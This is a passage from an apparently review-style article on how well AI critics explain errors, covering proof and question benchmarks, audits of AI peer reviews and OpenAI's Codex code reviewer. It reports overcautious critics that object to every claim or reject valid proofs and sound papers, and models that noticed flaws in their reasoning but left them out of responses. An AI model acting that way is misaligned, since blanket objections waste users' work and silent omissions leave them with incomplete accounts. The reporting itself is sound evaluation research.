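The ranking of critics also depends on the subject, so a model that explains errors well in one field may be a poor choice for another. On Lojban, where experts had checked arguments sentence by sentence, o3-mini ranked third on verdicts but first at naming errors, naming 72% of them. On legal arguments it named only 46%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 82%.

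More recent models still show a gap between verdicts and explanations. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs of problems from university courses, textbooks, contests and doctoral exams. Experts with PhD-level training judged each proof, analysed it and located its errors. Eleven models did the same, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared their analyses with the experts'.

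The study's main score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often a model accepts valid proofs and how often it rejects invalid ones. When a model's explanation also had to agree with the expert's, the average score fell by 9.0 points. The rate for invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points, while the rate for valid ones barely changed because a valid proof has no fatal error to explain.

Requiring a sound explanation lowered every model's score but changed the ranking little. GPT-5.5 ranked first on verdicts, with 76.0 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 74.1. Once explanations counted, DeepSeek ranked first, but its lead of 65.1 to 64.9 is effectively a tie. Most of the other models kept their places.

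### Critics that object to everything

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest verdict score of the eleven models because it rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs. But it adequately explained the errors in 35% of the invalid proofs, or about nine in ten of those it rejected. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% and adequately explained 55%, or about three in four of those it rejected. Opus does not necessarily understand errors better, because it may have rejected only the proofs with the plainest errors, which are also the easiest to explain.

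GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem, rejecting 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or harmless notation as a serious error. A test with only invalid proofs would not have revealed this strictness, and might have scored the model higher for it.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also shows the difference between finding many errors and explaining a few of them well. It tested 14 models that read both text and images. The flaws are in the user's question rather than in an answer. For example, the text may contradict the picture, or an image that the question depends on may be missing. The models get no instruction to look for flaws, and a model gets credit for detection only if its response explicitly states that something is wrong.

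Three models created about 12,000 flawed questions, mostly by rewriting text, editing images or removing parts. Other models and then graduate students screened them, leaving 3,146. A panel of three models graded each response in three steps:

- **Detection:** did the response say that the question was flawed?
- **Diagnosis:** was the explanation precise (2), relevant but missing the root cause (1), or irrelevant (0)?
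- **Remedy:** did the response correct the problem, ask a useful question or refuse for a good reason?

Qwen3-VL-235B detected the most flaws, 60%, and its diagnoses of those flaws scored an average of 1.47 out of 2. GPT-5.1 had the highest average diagnosis score, 1.79, but detected only 32% of the flaws. Counting undetected flaws as zero puts Qwen ahead, with an average of 0.88 to GPT-5.1's 0.57.

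The two models' diagnosis scores also cover different flaws. GPT-5.1 noticed 89% of the questions that nobody could answer from the evidence given, a kind of flaw that models generally explain well. It noticed only 0.4% of contradictions between two images, which are hard to diagnose, while Qwen noticed 35%. GPT-5.1 may also have benefited from having written 60% of the flaws that came from rewriting text.

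Qwen's higher detection rate came with more false alarms. It flagged 19% of the 639 questions that two validators had found to be sound, compared with under 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A diagnosis score that covers only detected flaws does not reflect these false alarms, so it should be reported with both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

The extreme case is a critic that objects every time. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review short claims about customer retention, advertising and public health. Some claims were valid, and others each contained one planted flaw. One flawed claim reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the true interval should be dozens of times wider.

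All six models criticised every claim, valid or not, so their verdicts didn't distinguish valid claims from flawed ones. The only useful measure was how often their reviews named the specific flaw. The models named the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews, but named an impossibly small p-value in the advertising claim in only 0% to 23%. GPT-5.4 named the p-value flaw most often, but was the worst at naming an implausibly high correlation in the public health claim, which it did in 20% of reviews, compared with 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

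All these scores cover only the flaws that a model mentions. Li and colleagues could also read the reasoning of five of their models, and on average 46% of the flaws that a model noticed there never appeared in its response. This is direct evidence that models can notice an error without stating it. However, these models had no instruction to criticise the question, and an explicit request for a critique might recover many of the missing flaws.

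### How many of the reasons have to match?

A planted flaw usually has one right explanation, but several reasons can support a critic's choice of the better of two answers. It matters how many of those reasons the critic must give, and two 2026 studies that use the HelpSteer3 dataset seem at first to disagree about this.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues counted how many of the human reasons each of 19 models gave, using the same one-to-one matching as their training method. They began with 250 comparisons from each of four areas (general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks) and kept those with three to seven human reasons. Each model listed its five most important reasons, and a Qwen3 model graded the matches.

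Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. o3 and o3-mini were indistinguishable on verdict accuracy, but o3-mini matched only slightly more than half as many reasons as o3. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but well behind it on reasons. The limit of five reasons stops a model from listing everything it can think of. It also caps the score at 71%, because a model can match at most five of seven human reasons.

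*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a less demanding test. For correct verdicts only, a grader checked whether the critic's reasons included the decisive ones. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with reasoning failed this check for 12% of its correct verdicts, while RRM-32B, an open model trained specifically to compare answers, failed it for 59%.

A strong model's reasons can look mostly right on one measure and mostly missing on another. Suppose a person gives four reasons, one of which decides the matter, and the critic gives only that one. The critic passes Lai and colleagues' check but scores 25% on Wang and colleagues' measure. The decisive reason may be enough for somebody choosing an answer, but somebody fixing the answer needs the other three as well.

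The two studies also differ in who wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge several people's comments into one explanation. Their other two datasets record only which answer is better, so they gave Gemini 3 Pro the verdict and asked it to explain why. Gemini 3 Pro was also the grader and one of the models tested. It ranked first, failing the check on under 2% of its correct verdicts in each of those two datasets. This is weak evidence that its reasoning is best, because a model's reasoning is likely to match explanations it wrote itself.

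Comparisons between other models avoid the most obvious part of this problem. On PPE-Preference, one of those datasets, RRM-32B picked the better answer 65.1% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning did so 64.7% of the time. But RRM-32B's reasons failed the check for 62% of its correct verdicts, compared with 7% for GPT-5. Counting only correct verdicts with reasons that passed the check, GPT-5 scores 59% and RRM-32B scores 25%.

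Estimates of how often a model is right for the wrong reason vary. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 5%, 8% and 12% on Lai and colleagues' three datasets, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found 26%. The tasks, references and graders all differed, and any of these could explain much of the gap.

Matching a critique against an expert's explanation does seem to measure something useful, though. Lai and colleagues used several critics as reward models to train the same chat model. The chat model's resulting quality correlated only weakly with the critics' verdict accuracy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the dataset), but strongly with how often they gave both the right verdict and the right reasons (0.92 to 0.96). These coefficients are uncertain because the comparison covers only a handful of critics, several of which the team had trained itself. Two of the critics, RRM-32B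 and Qwen3-14B, gave almost equally accurate verdicts, but training with Qwen3-14B improved the chat model, while training with RRM-32B made its performance collapse.

### How far can the grader be trusted?

Every one of these results depends on a model that decides whether two explanations describe the same error. The studies checked it in very different ways:

| Study | How the researchers checked the grader | Result |
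|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and Goley | One author labelled 100 reviews | 95% agreement, kappa 0.90 |
| Li and colleagues | Three annotators labelled 180 responses | For diagnosis, 75% agreement, kappa 0.71 |
| Kong and colleagues | Comparison with experts' assessments | 96.7% agreement |
| Lai and colleagues | People labelled 53 critiques by one model | F1 of 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | A second model repeated the grading | Nearly identical scores |
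| Recchia and colleagues | No human check reported | – |

Pradhan and Goley's check is the easiest to interpret. The grader and the author disagreed about five reviews, and in all five the author counted the planted flaw as named and the grader did not. The author counted 44 successes and the grader 39, so the published rates may be about a tenth too low. This is less worrying than the opposite error, which would give models credit for flaws they missed. However, the author who labelled the reviews had also helped design the test, and a second person might have judged some of them differently.

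The grader in MMPCBench, a panel of models, did less well, probably because its task was harder. It had to distinguish an explanation that finds the root cause from one that is merely relevant, which people also find difficult. The three annotators' agreement on diagnosis was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The panel therefore agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. But its diagnosis differed from the human majority in a quarter of cases, so small differences between models' diagnosis scores mean little.

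The kappa of 0.71 may also overstate the agreement. If two raters use three grades equally often, they agree by chance a third of the time, and 75% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.63. The published kappa is higher, so it probably includes partial credit for cases where the panel and the annotators were only one grade apart.

Kong and colleagues' 96.7% agreement rate includes agreement by chance, but it is plausible because their grader had a detailed expert analysis to compare with. Lai and colleagues' check is small and covers only critiques by Qwen3-14B. It tests only whether the grader can compare a critique with Gemini's reference, not whether the reference is right.

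Wang and colleagues replaced their grader with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the two sets of scores were almost the same (R² = 0.983). The ranking is therefore not explained by one grader's peculiarities, but both graders could still make the same mistakes, such as accepting a vague reason as a match for a specific one. Checking for shared mistakes would require human labels.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may favour some styles of explanation, which could have affected their legal results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations matched the reference for 82% of flawed sentences, while an independent attorney's matched for only 59%. The model may have found the recorded problems more often, or the grader, another Claude model, may be better at matching a thorough, explicit explanation to the reference than a lawyer's brief note.

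### Real errors that the expert missed

The main objection to this method is that a critic may find a real error that the expert did not record, as in the car example. Better critics should do this more often.

The FindTheFlaws data show how incomplete one expert's list of errors can be. Two doctors independently checked 2,383 sentences from arguments about surgery. At least one doctor saw a problem in 1,077 sentences, but in 479 of these (44%) the other saw none. Some of these problems were surely false alarms, and one doctor was a surgical resident while the other was a general practitioner. But if the researchers had used only one doctor's list, a critic that agreed with the other would often have been marked down. The researchers excluded the disputed sentences from their tests, which makes the reference more reliable but removes cases where a good critic could have told experts something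 new.

Experts who agree that something is wrong may still explain it differently. In the medical set, an independent clinician's explanation matched the recorded one in only 34% of cases, compared with 66% for o3-mini. Elsewhere in FindTheFlaws, programmers looked for faults in GPT-4's arguments about whether code was correct. When the argument reached the wrong conclusion, a second programmer's explanation matched the first's 60% of the time. When it reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, like critique D of the Python function, the second programmer matched only 26% of the time, so the best model's 24% can't be called poor. For most of those arguments, only one of the two programmers had noticed any flaw.

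For their science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked the specialists to give each flawed solution one clear first error. Even so, a model shown both the correct and flawed solutions agreed with the specialists about the first error only 74% of the time. A critic loses no points for extra claims on this test, but it gets no credit if it names another real error instead of the recorded one.

Kong and colleagues had experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, rather than mark only the first error, as is usual. They did this because a proof often contains a harmless slip before the step that ruins it. A critic that skips the slip and names the fatal error can therefore do well. But the experts marked the location of only the first fatal error, so a critic that finds a later one might still lose points.

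In MMPCBench, an explanation that is relevant but misses the planted cause gets half credit. Li and colleagues also found that some supposedly sound questions from their source datasets were flawed, so they kept a question for the false-alarm test only if two validators approved it. Otherwise, a model could have been penalised for correctly pointing out a flaw.

A further test used 50 questions with two planted flaws each. The model that most often identified both did so for 27% of the questions, although it noticed some problem in 74%. Most questions in the benchmark have only one planted flaw, so its main scores provide little evidence of whether critiques find every flaw.

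Wang and colleagues measure only recall, so they don't penalise an unlisted reason, though it takes up one of the five places. Pradhan and Goley count a review as a failure if it misses the planted flaw, even if it raises another sound objection. This is reasonable, since they wanted to know whether models recognise that particular flaw.

Lai and colleagues admit that a strict grader could reject a valid reason because it differs from the reference. They reply that this seldom matters, because the strongest models mostly give the same reasons as the reference. This is not convincing, because a strong model wrote the references, and strong models may have learned the same habits and may overlook the same things.

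A better remedy is to show experts the claims that match nothing in the expert's explanation and ask which ones identify real errors. None of these studies reports doing this, and it would lose much of the effort saved, since experts would again have to read critiques. Without this check, an unmatched claim could be an invented error or a real one that the expert's explanation missed, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

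## Expert audits of errors flagged in scientific papers

When a critic reports an error that no expert has listed, someone has to check the text to see whether the error is there. A few research teams have done this for scientific papers, which are long and specialised and rarely come with a full list of their errors. Editors' decisions are too inconsistent to replace this check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

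### Checking every flag by hand

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and miscalculated table entries. GPT-5 first lists possible mistakes. A second GPT-5 pass discards those that look false and marks some of the rest as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Both passes are instructed to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers.

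The researchers randomly sampled 60 papers from those with at least one flag marked substantive and checked all 316 flags in them. They confirmed that 263 were correct, a precision of 83%.

One flag concerned a proof about graph neural networks. The proof assumed that two graphs with the same overall representation must have the same end nodes. But the representation pools the nodes' features into an unordered collection, so a match shows only that the collections are equal. Another flag concerned a paper that listed a dataset as having 30 million pairs, when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so GPT-5 must have learned the dataset's size in training.

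Most of the confirmed mistakes were less serious than these. The researchers considered 86 of them substantive, which is a third of the confirmed mistakes and 27% of all flags. The substantive share would probably be lower in papers chosen at random, because only 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published, had any flag marked substantive.

The checker was fairly good at telling which mistakes mattered. It marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed on 62 of them. From these counts, Cohen's kappa is about 0.66. An author who read only the flags marked substantive would therefore see 62 of the 86 mistakes the researchers considered substantive.

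The people who checked the flags had also built the checker, and they knew that every flag came from it. They read its reasoning before judging each flag, which could have made them more likely to accept a plausible but false claim. Including some flags known to be false would have shown how often this happened. Still, they work in the field and were checking questions with a right answer, so the 83% figure is probably close to correct for these papers.

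The study's best-known result, a rise in flags per NeurIPS paper from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, is less certain because almost none of those flags have been checked. If the checker makes more false claims about newer papers, for example because it has less information about their subjects, those errors could account for part of the rise.

### Criticisms that are a matter of judgement

Much of a scientific review concerns questions that have no simple right answer, such as whether a paper needs another experiment. To audit these too, Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged its significance, and if it was at least somewhat significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough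 evidence for it.

The AI reviewers were agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could read the same early version of the manuscript as the human reviewers, along with any supplementary files and code. In a review of a paper about simulating molecules, one agent objected that a central calculation could fail as the simulation collected more data. It quoted the line of code responsible and the software's documentation, and reported that running the calculation on a problematic input produced an error. One of the paper's human reviewers had asked for a comparison with another common method.

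GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best-rated human. All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

Comparing the AI reviewers with the best of up to three human reviewers is a demanding test, but other parts of the design helped them. They could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, so an agent could leave out its weaker points. The agents also had to attach quotations to each criticism, and evidence was one of the three things the scientists rated. Human reviewers have less reason to quote a paper to the people who wrote it. The quotations probably also made it obvious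 which criticisms came from an AI.

GPT-5.2's lead is less clear for whole reviews. The study's project page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, reports that GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best-rated human review for 48.6% of papers. This may be consistent with the higher score for single criticisms, because a review with twice as many criticisms can contain more good ones even if a smaller share are good.

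About a quarter of the issues that the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review, but the audit could still credit the correct ones. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than the quality of the first might suggest.

Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect AI criticisms to models not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, or treating minor issues as serious. Errors of the first two kinds are hard for an outsider to catch. For example, a claim that a paper omits some control looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the supplement where the control appears.

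### How many errors go unnoticed

An audit of a critic's claims doesn't reveal the errors the critic missed, so researchers measure recall by planting errors. These may differ from scientists' own errors.

Bianchi and colleagues made three copies of each of five of their own papers and inserted six errors into each copy. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of the 90 errors. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on incorrect references to equations, tables and figures (54%). References may be harder because a model has to look elsewhere in the paper to check them, whereas it can often check a formula where it appears.

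*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used more damaging errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro edited papers from a leading machine-learning conference so that a key claim no longer held. Filtering out trivial edits left 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error, and an automatic procedure checked whether the planted error was among them.

| Model | Error in the first 3 passages | Error in the first 10 passages |
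|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A reader who checked the ten passages GPT-5 suggested per paper would have found the planted error in four papers out of ten. Some of the other passages may have contained real errors, although Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely. The score measures only whether GPT-5 located the error, not whether it explained the error correctly.

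Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which used GPT-5, found 60% of planted errors, while the best score in FLAWS, also from GPT-5, was 39%. The checker's second pass can't explain its higher recall, because that pass only removes flags. Its errors were probably easier to find, since they included miscalculations and typos in formulas, whereas every error in FLAWS had to undermine a main claim while leaving the paper looking sound.

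These results are for 2025 models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer and older systems on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They planted 357 errors of four types: mathematical errors, numerical errors, citation errors and general issues such as contradictions. Each type had three levels of severity. For example, a subtle numerical error changes the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, and a blatant one makes a set of percentages add up to more than 100.

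Detailed instructions greatly increased the share of planted errors found. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37% when given a 978-line prompt that told it what to check. Claude Code, a coding agent, improved from 29% to 61% with similar instructions, using the same model and tools. The agent read each paper and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' calculations when given the long one. So an error's absence from a general review is weak evidence that the model could not have found it.

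Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which must retrieve and read cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical did not have a similar lead, apparently because the models had already learned more of the literature.

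### False flags on unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each system on the original preprints and measured the share of its flags that were clearly false. The table shows the results for some of the systems on the astrophysics papers.

| System | Planted errors found | Flags on the originals judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 5.2% |
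| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 3.4% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 2.8% |

With the short prompt, Opus made hardly any claims about mathematics or numbers, which are more likely to be wrong than general remarks. This may partly explain why only 1.0% of its flags were false. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of all false flags in both fields.

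The share of flags that are false can also rise while the number of false flags falls. On the machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 flags (9%) were false with the short prompt, and 9 of 69 (13%) were false with the long one. The long prompt mostly removed general remarks, which are rarely wrong.

No person decided which flags were false. Panels of models judged the general issues and citations, a program checked the numbers after GPT-4.1 had turned each claim into a calculation, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematics. If that module wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, Skepthical can make such claims and pass its own test, while a rival may lose credit for a correct claim the module can't verify. A person checked the models' decisions on only one paper, and only those about whether reviewers had found the planted errors. The ranking of systems by planted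 errors found is therefore more reliable than the false-flag rates, although it too depends mostly on model judges.

The 67% also seems hard to reconcile with Bianchi and colleagues' audit. Over half of their checker's flags concerned mathematics. If two-thirds of those had been false, the checker's overall precision could not have been much above 64%, but people confirmed 83% of the flags they checked. The second GPT-5 pass may have removed many false claims, and published papers may differ from new preprints. But the people who checked the flags could also have been too lenient, or the mathematics module too strict. An independent mathematician could probably settle this by reading a few dozen flags from each study.

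The two studies also count different things. Zubeldia and colleagues count only clearly false flags against a system, not ambiguous ones, and they used GPT-4.1 to remove tentative criticisms before judging. Their low rates, below 10% for most systems, therefore don't mean that over 90% of what a system wrote was correct.

### Methodological errors in clinical trials

Medicine has an unusually large human baseline for this kind of test. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers took three articles that a journal had already accepted, added nine major and five minor errors to each, and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article, and on average they found about three of the nine major errors or slightly fewer.

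In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a medRxiv preprint that extends this 2008 experiment to AI. The team gave the manuscripts to 15 models. Because the models might have seen the old articles and their errors in training, the team also gave them randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, gives detection rates of 53% to 99% for the models and about 27% for people. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the errors and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 96% overall and 99% in the newer papers, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish report.

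Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result, since Opus did at least as well on the new trials. The gap between models and people is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates how much better the models are at recognising errors. The reviewers in 2008 did not know about the planted errors. A reviewer who has found two or three serious faults has enough reason to recommend rejection and little reason to look for more.

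Two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed answer key, with authorship hidden. Matching a review to a known error is among the easier tasks for a model judge, so this part of the design is reasonable, though both judges and the winning model come from Anthropic. The answer key measures only recall, so false claims don't lower a model's score.

The results were much worse in another October study. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of them. The two studies used different models, and two of Hamroun's had open weights, which may account for some of the gap. Hamroun also chose flaws specific to each field, whereas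 the clinical errors belonged to 14 standard types, such as faulty randomisation, that any guide to reviewing trials would cover. A model that checks for a standard list of errors should do better on those than on a flaw peculiar to, say, cell biology.

The models in Hamroun's study also recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews of the unaltered articles. Hamroun treats this as low specificity, meaning that the models object to sound papers. This is only partly convincing, because a paper can pass review at a leading journal and still have serious problems, and nobody checked the individual objections. The disagreement between models is better evidence. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all 200, so at least one was badly calibrated, and the second model's recommendation gave an editor no information.

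### Preferring a review is different from confirming its claims

Many comparisons of AI and human reviewers assess which review is better overall without checking individual claims. These preferences can reflect qualities that authors and editors care about, such as whether a review is thorough, clear and easy to act on, but they don't show that its claims are correct. For example, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people, even though CriticGPT's contained more false claims. Xi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people's evaluations of reviews were biased towards style over substance.

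The largest survey shows that people can prefer AI reviews while considering them less accurate. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where each of the 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one AI review and at least two human ones. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its review. Authors and committee members could answer a survey about any review, rating their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2.

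Respondents favoured the AI reviews on six of nine criteria across 5,834 responses. The AI reviews led most on identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), and also led on raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61) and on thoroughness (0.48). But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors themselves (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Similarly, when the 45 scientists rated single criticisms, the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human but still compared well overall.

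The survey was voluntary and every AI review was labelled, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected any answer. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors giving 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may well resent a human reviewer who recommended rejecting their paper, whereas the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Nobody checked these impressions against the reviews themselves.

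King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, hid the source of each review and used much better human reviews. The drafts and human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. The study included all 124 eligible drafts from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews, which avoids the most obvious kind of selection, where researchers pick papers that suit their argument. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about the review they had received, 88% rated its quality high or very high.

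Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI reviews won by wide margins in every area, from theory to figures and tables.

In this main comparison, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews and not the paper. It could tell which review was more detailed or better argued, but an invented problem would often have looked as good as a real one. King and Worthington later repeated the comparison and gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and did not prefer the human review of any pair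 in both orders.

A model may also favour text written by another model, even one from a different company. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each without knowing which review the AI had written. The editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese report. Their choices make it unlikely that the result is due only to one model's bias. But 30 judgements by three people are a small sample, and experienced editors could still recognise an AI's characteristic prose with the names hidden.

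King and Worthington report that, in a separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and no fabricated sources. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for the best human reviewers and earlier models. The difference may be entirely due to Opus 4.8 being a newer model. The checks also differed. Comparing a claim with the manuscript exposes a misreading of the paper but often can't settle whether an objection to its method is sound, whereas Kim and colleagues had a scientist from the same subfield decide this.

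Other comparisons of whole reviews disagree. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, by Zancanaro and colleagues, two editors at a cardiology journal compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing the source of each review. On five of the seven criteria, the editors gave higher ratings to the AI reviews, which came from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

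Differences between the models and their instructions could explain much of this, since the same model can find two or three times as many planted errors with a better prompt. The *BMJ Open* study also assessed something different, the detail and variety of the points. A journal's several reviewers may together raise a wider range of points than one model, even if an editor would rather read the model's report. These comparisons don't show whether the models' or the reviewers' points were true.

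How much a false criticism matters depends on who uses the review. Authors can usually recognise and ignore a false criticism of their own draft because they know what they did, but an editor deciding whether to reject the paper often can't. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the evidence a "limited demonstration" that AI reviews can help to improve papers, and argues that decisions about publication still need an accountable editor.

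## Records from deployed code review

Programmers review one another's work many times a day. When someone proposes a change to a project's shared code, called a pull request, colleagues comment on it before it is merged. AI critics now write many of these comments. The author of the change knows the code and has to either act on each comment or ignore it, so researchers get tens of thousands of judgements without extra work. These judgements are harder to interpret than ratings, because people sometimes ignore true comments and act on false ones.

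### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the critic built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The critic reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

Most earlier tools showed the model only the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. This is fast, but a change can look correct in the diff and still break a function in another file. The Codex critic can search the whole repository and run its code and tests. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

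OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced software engineers rated models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the diff, made many high-impact comments but also many false ones. Comments by the specially trained GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. The engineers rated only the comments that the models made, so the evaluation is better evidence of precision than of recall.

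### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a critic that wastes their time. Their rule is that the expected value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The cost saved is the harm avoided by fixing the bug now. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a critic is 80% sure of a bug that would cost an hour later, the comment is worth 41 minutes:

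0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41

If it is only 20% sure of a bug that would cost 20 minutes, the comment does more harm than good:

0.2 × 20 − 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −9

With these figures, a 20-minute bug is worth reporting only if the critic's confidence is above 50%, but 22% is enough for a one-hour bug. A nitpick that saves 2 minutes but takes 5 to check loses the developer 3 minutes, even if it is certainly true.

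The rule works only if the critic's confidence matches its accuracy. In the second case, where its chance of being right was 20%, a confidence of 80% would put the comment's value at plus 9 minutes instead of minus 9. The time at stake also differs between projects, so developers can instruct the critic to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many as possible. CriticGPT's developers controlled the same trade-off between precision and recall through the length of its critiques.

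When a critic checks code during the training of a code-writing model, nobody has to read its comments, so checking takes almost no effort and an occasional false alarm does little damage. If checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, a 20-minute bug is worth reporting at any probability above 5%. A missed bug, however, may teach the model to write more bugs like it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore favour recall in training and precision in deployment.

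They also warn against using the same critic for both training and deployment. A critic used in training can have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed one often must infer what the code's author intended. A code-writing model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may also produce overly cautious or stylised code. These arguments are sensible, but the team doesn't report an experiment comparing one shared critic with two separate ones.

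### What the authors did

Code authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments. The rate was 46% for code changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. Over 80% of outside users' reactions to comments were positive.

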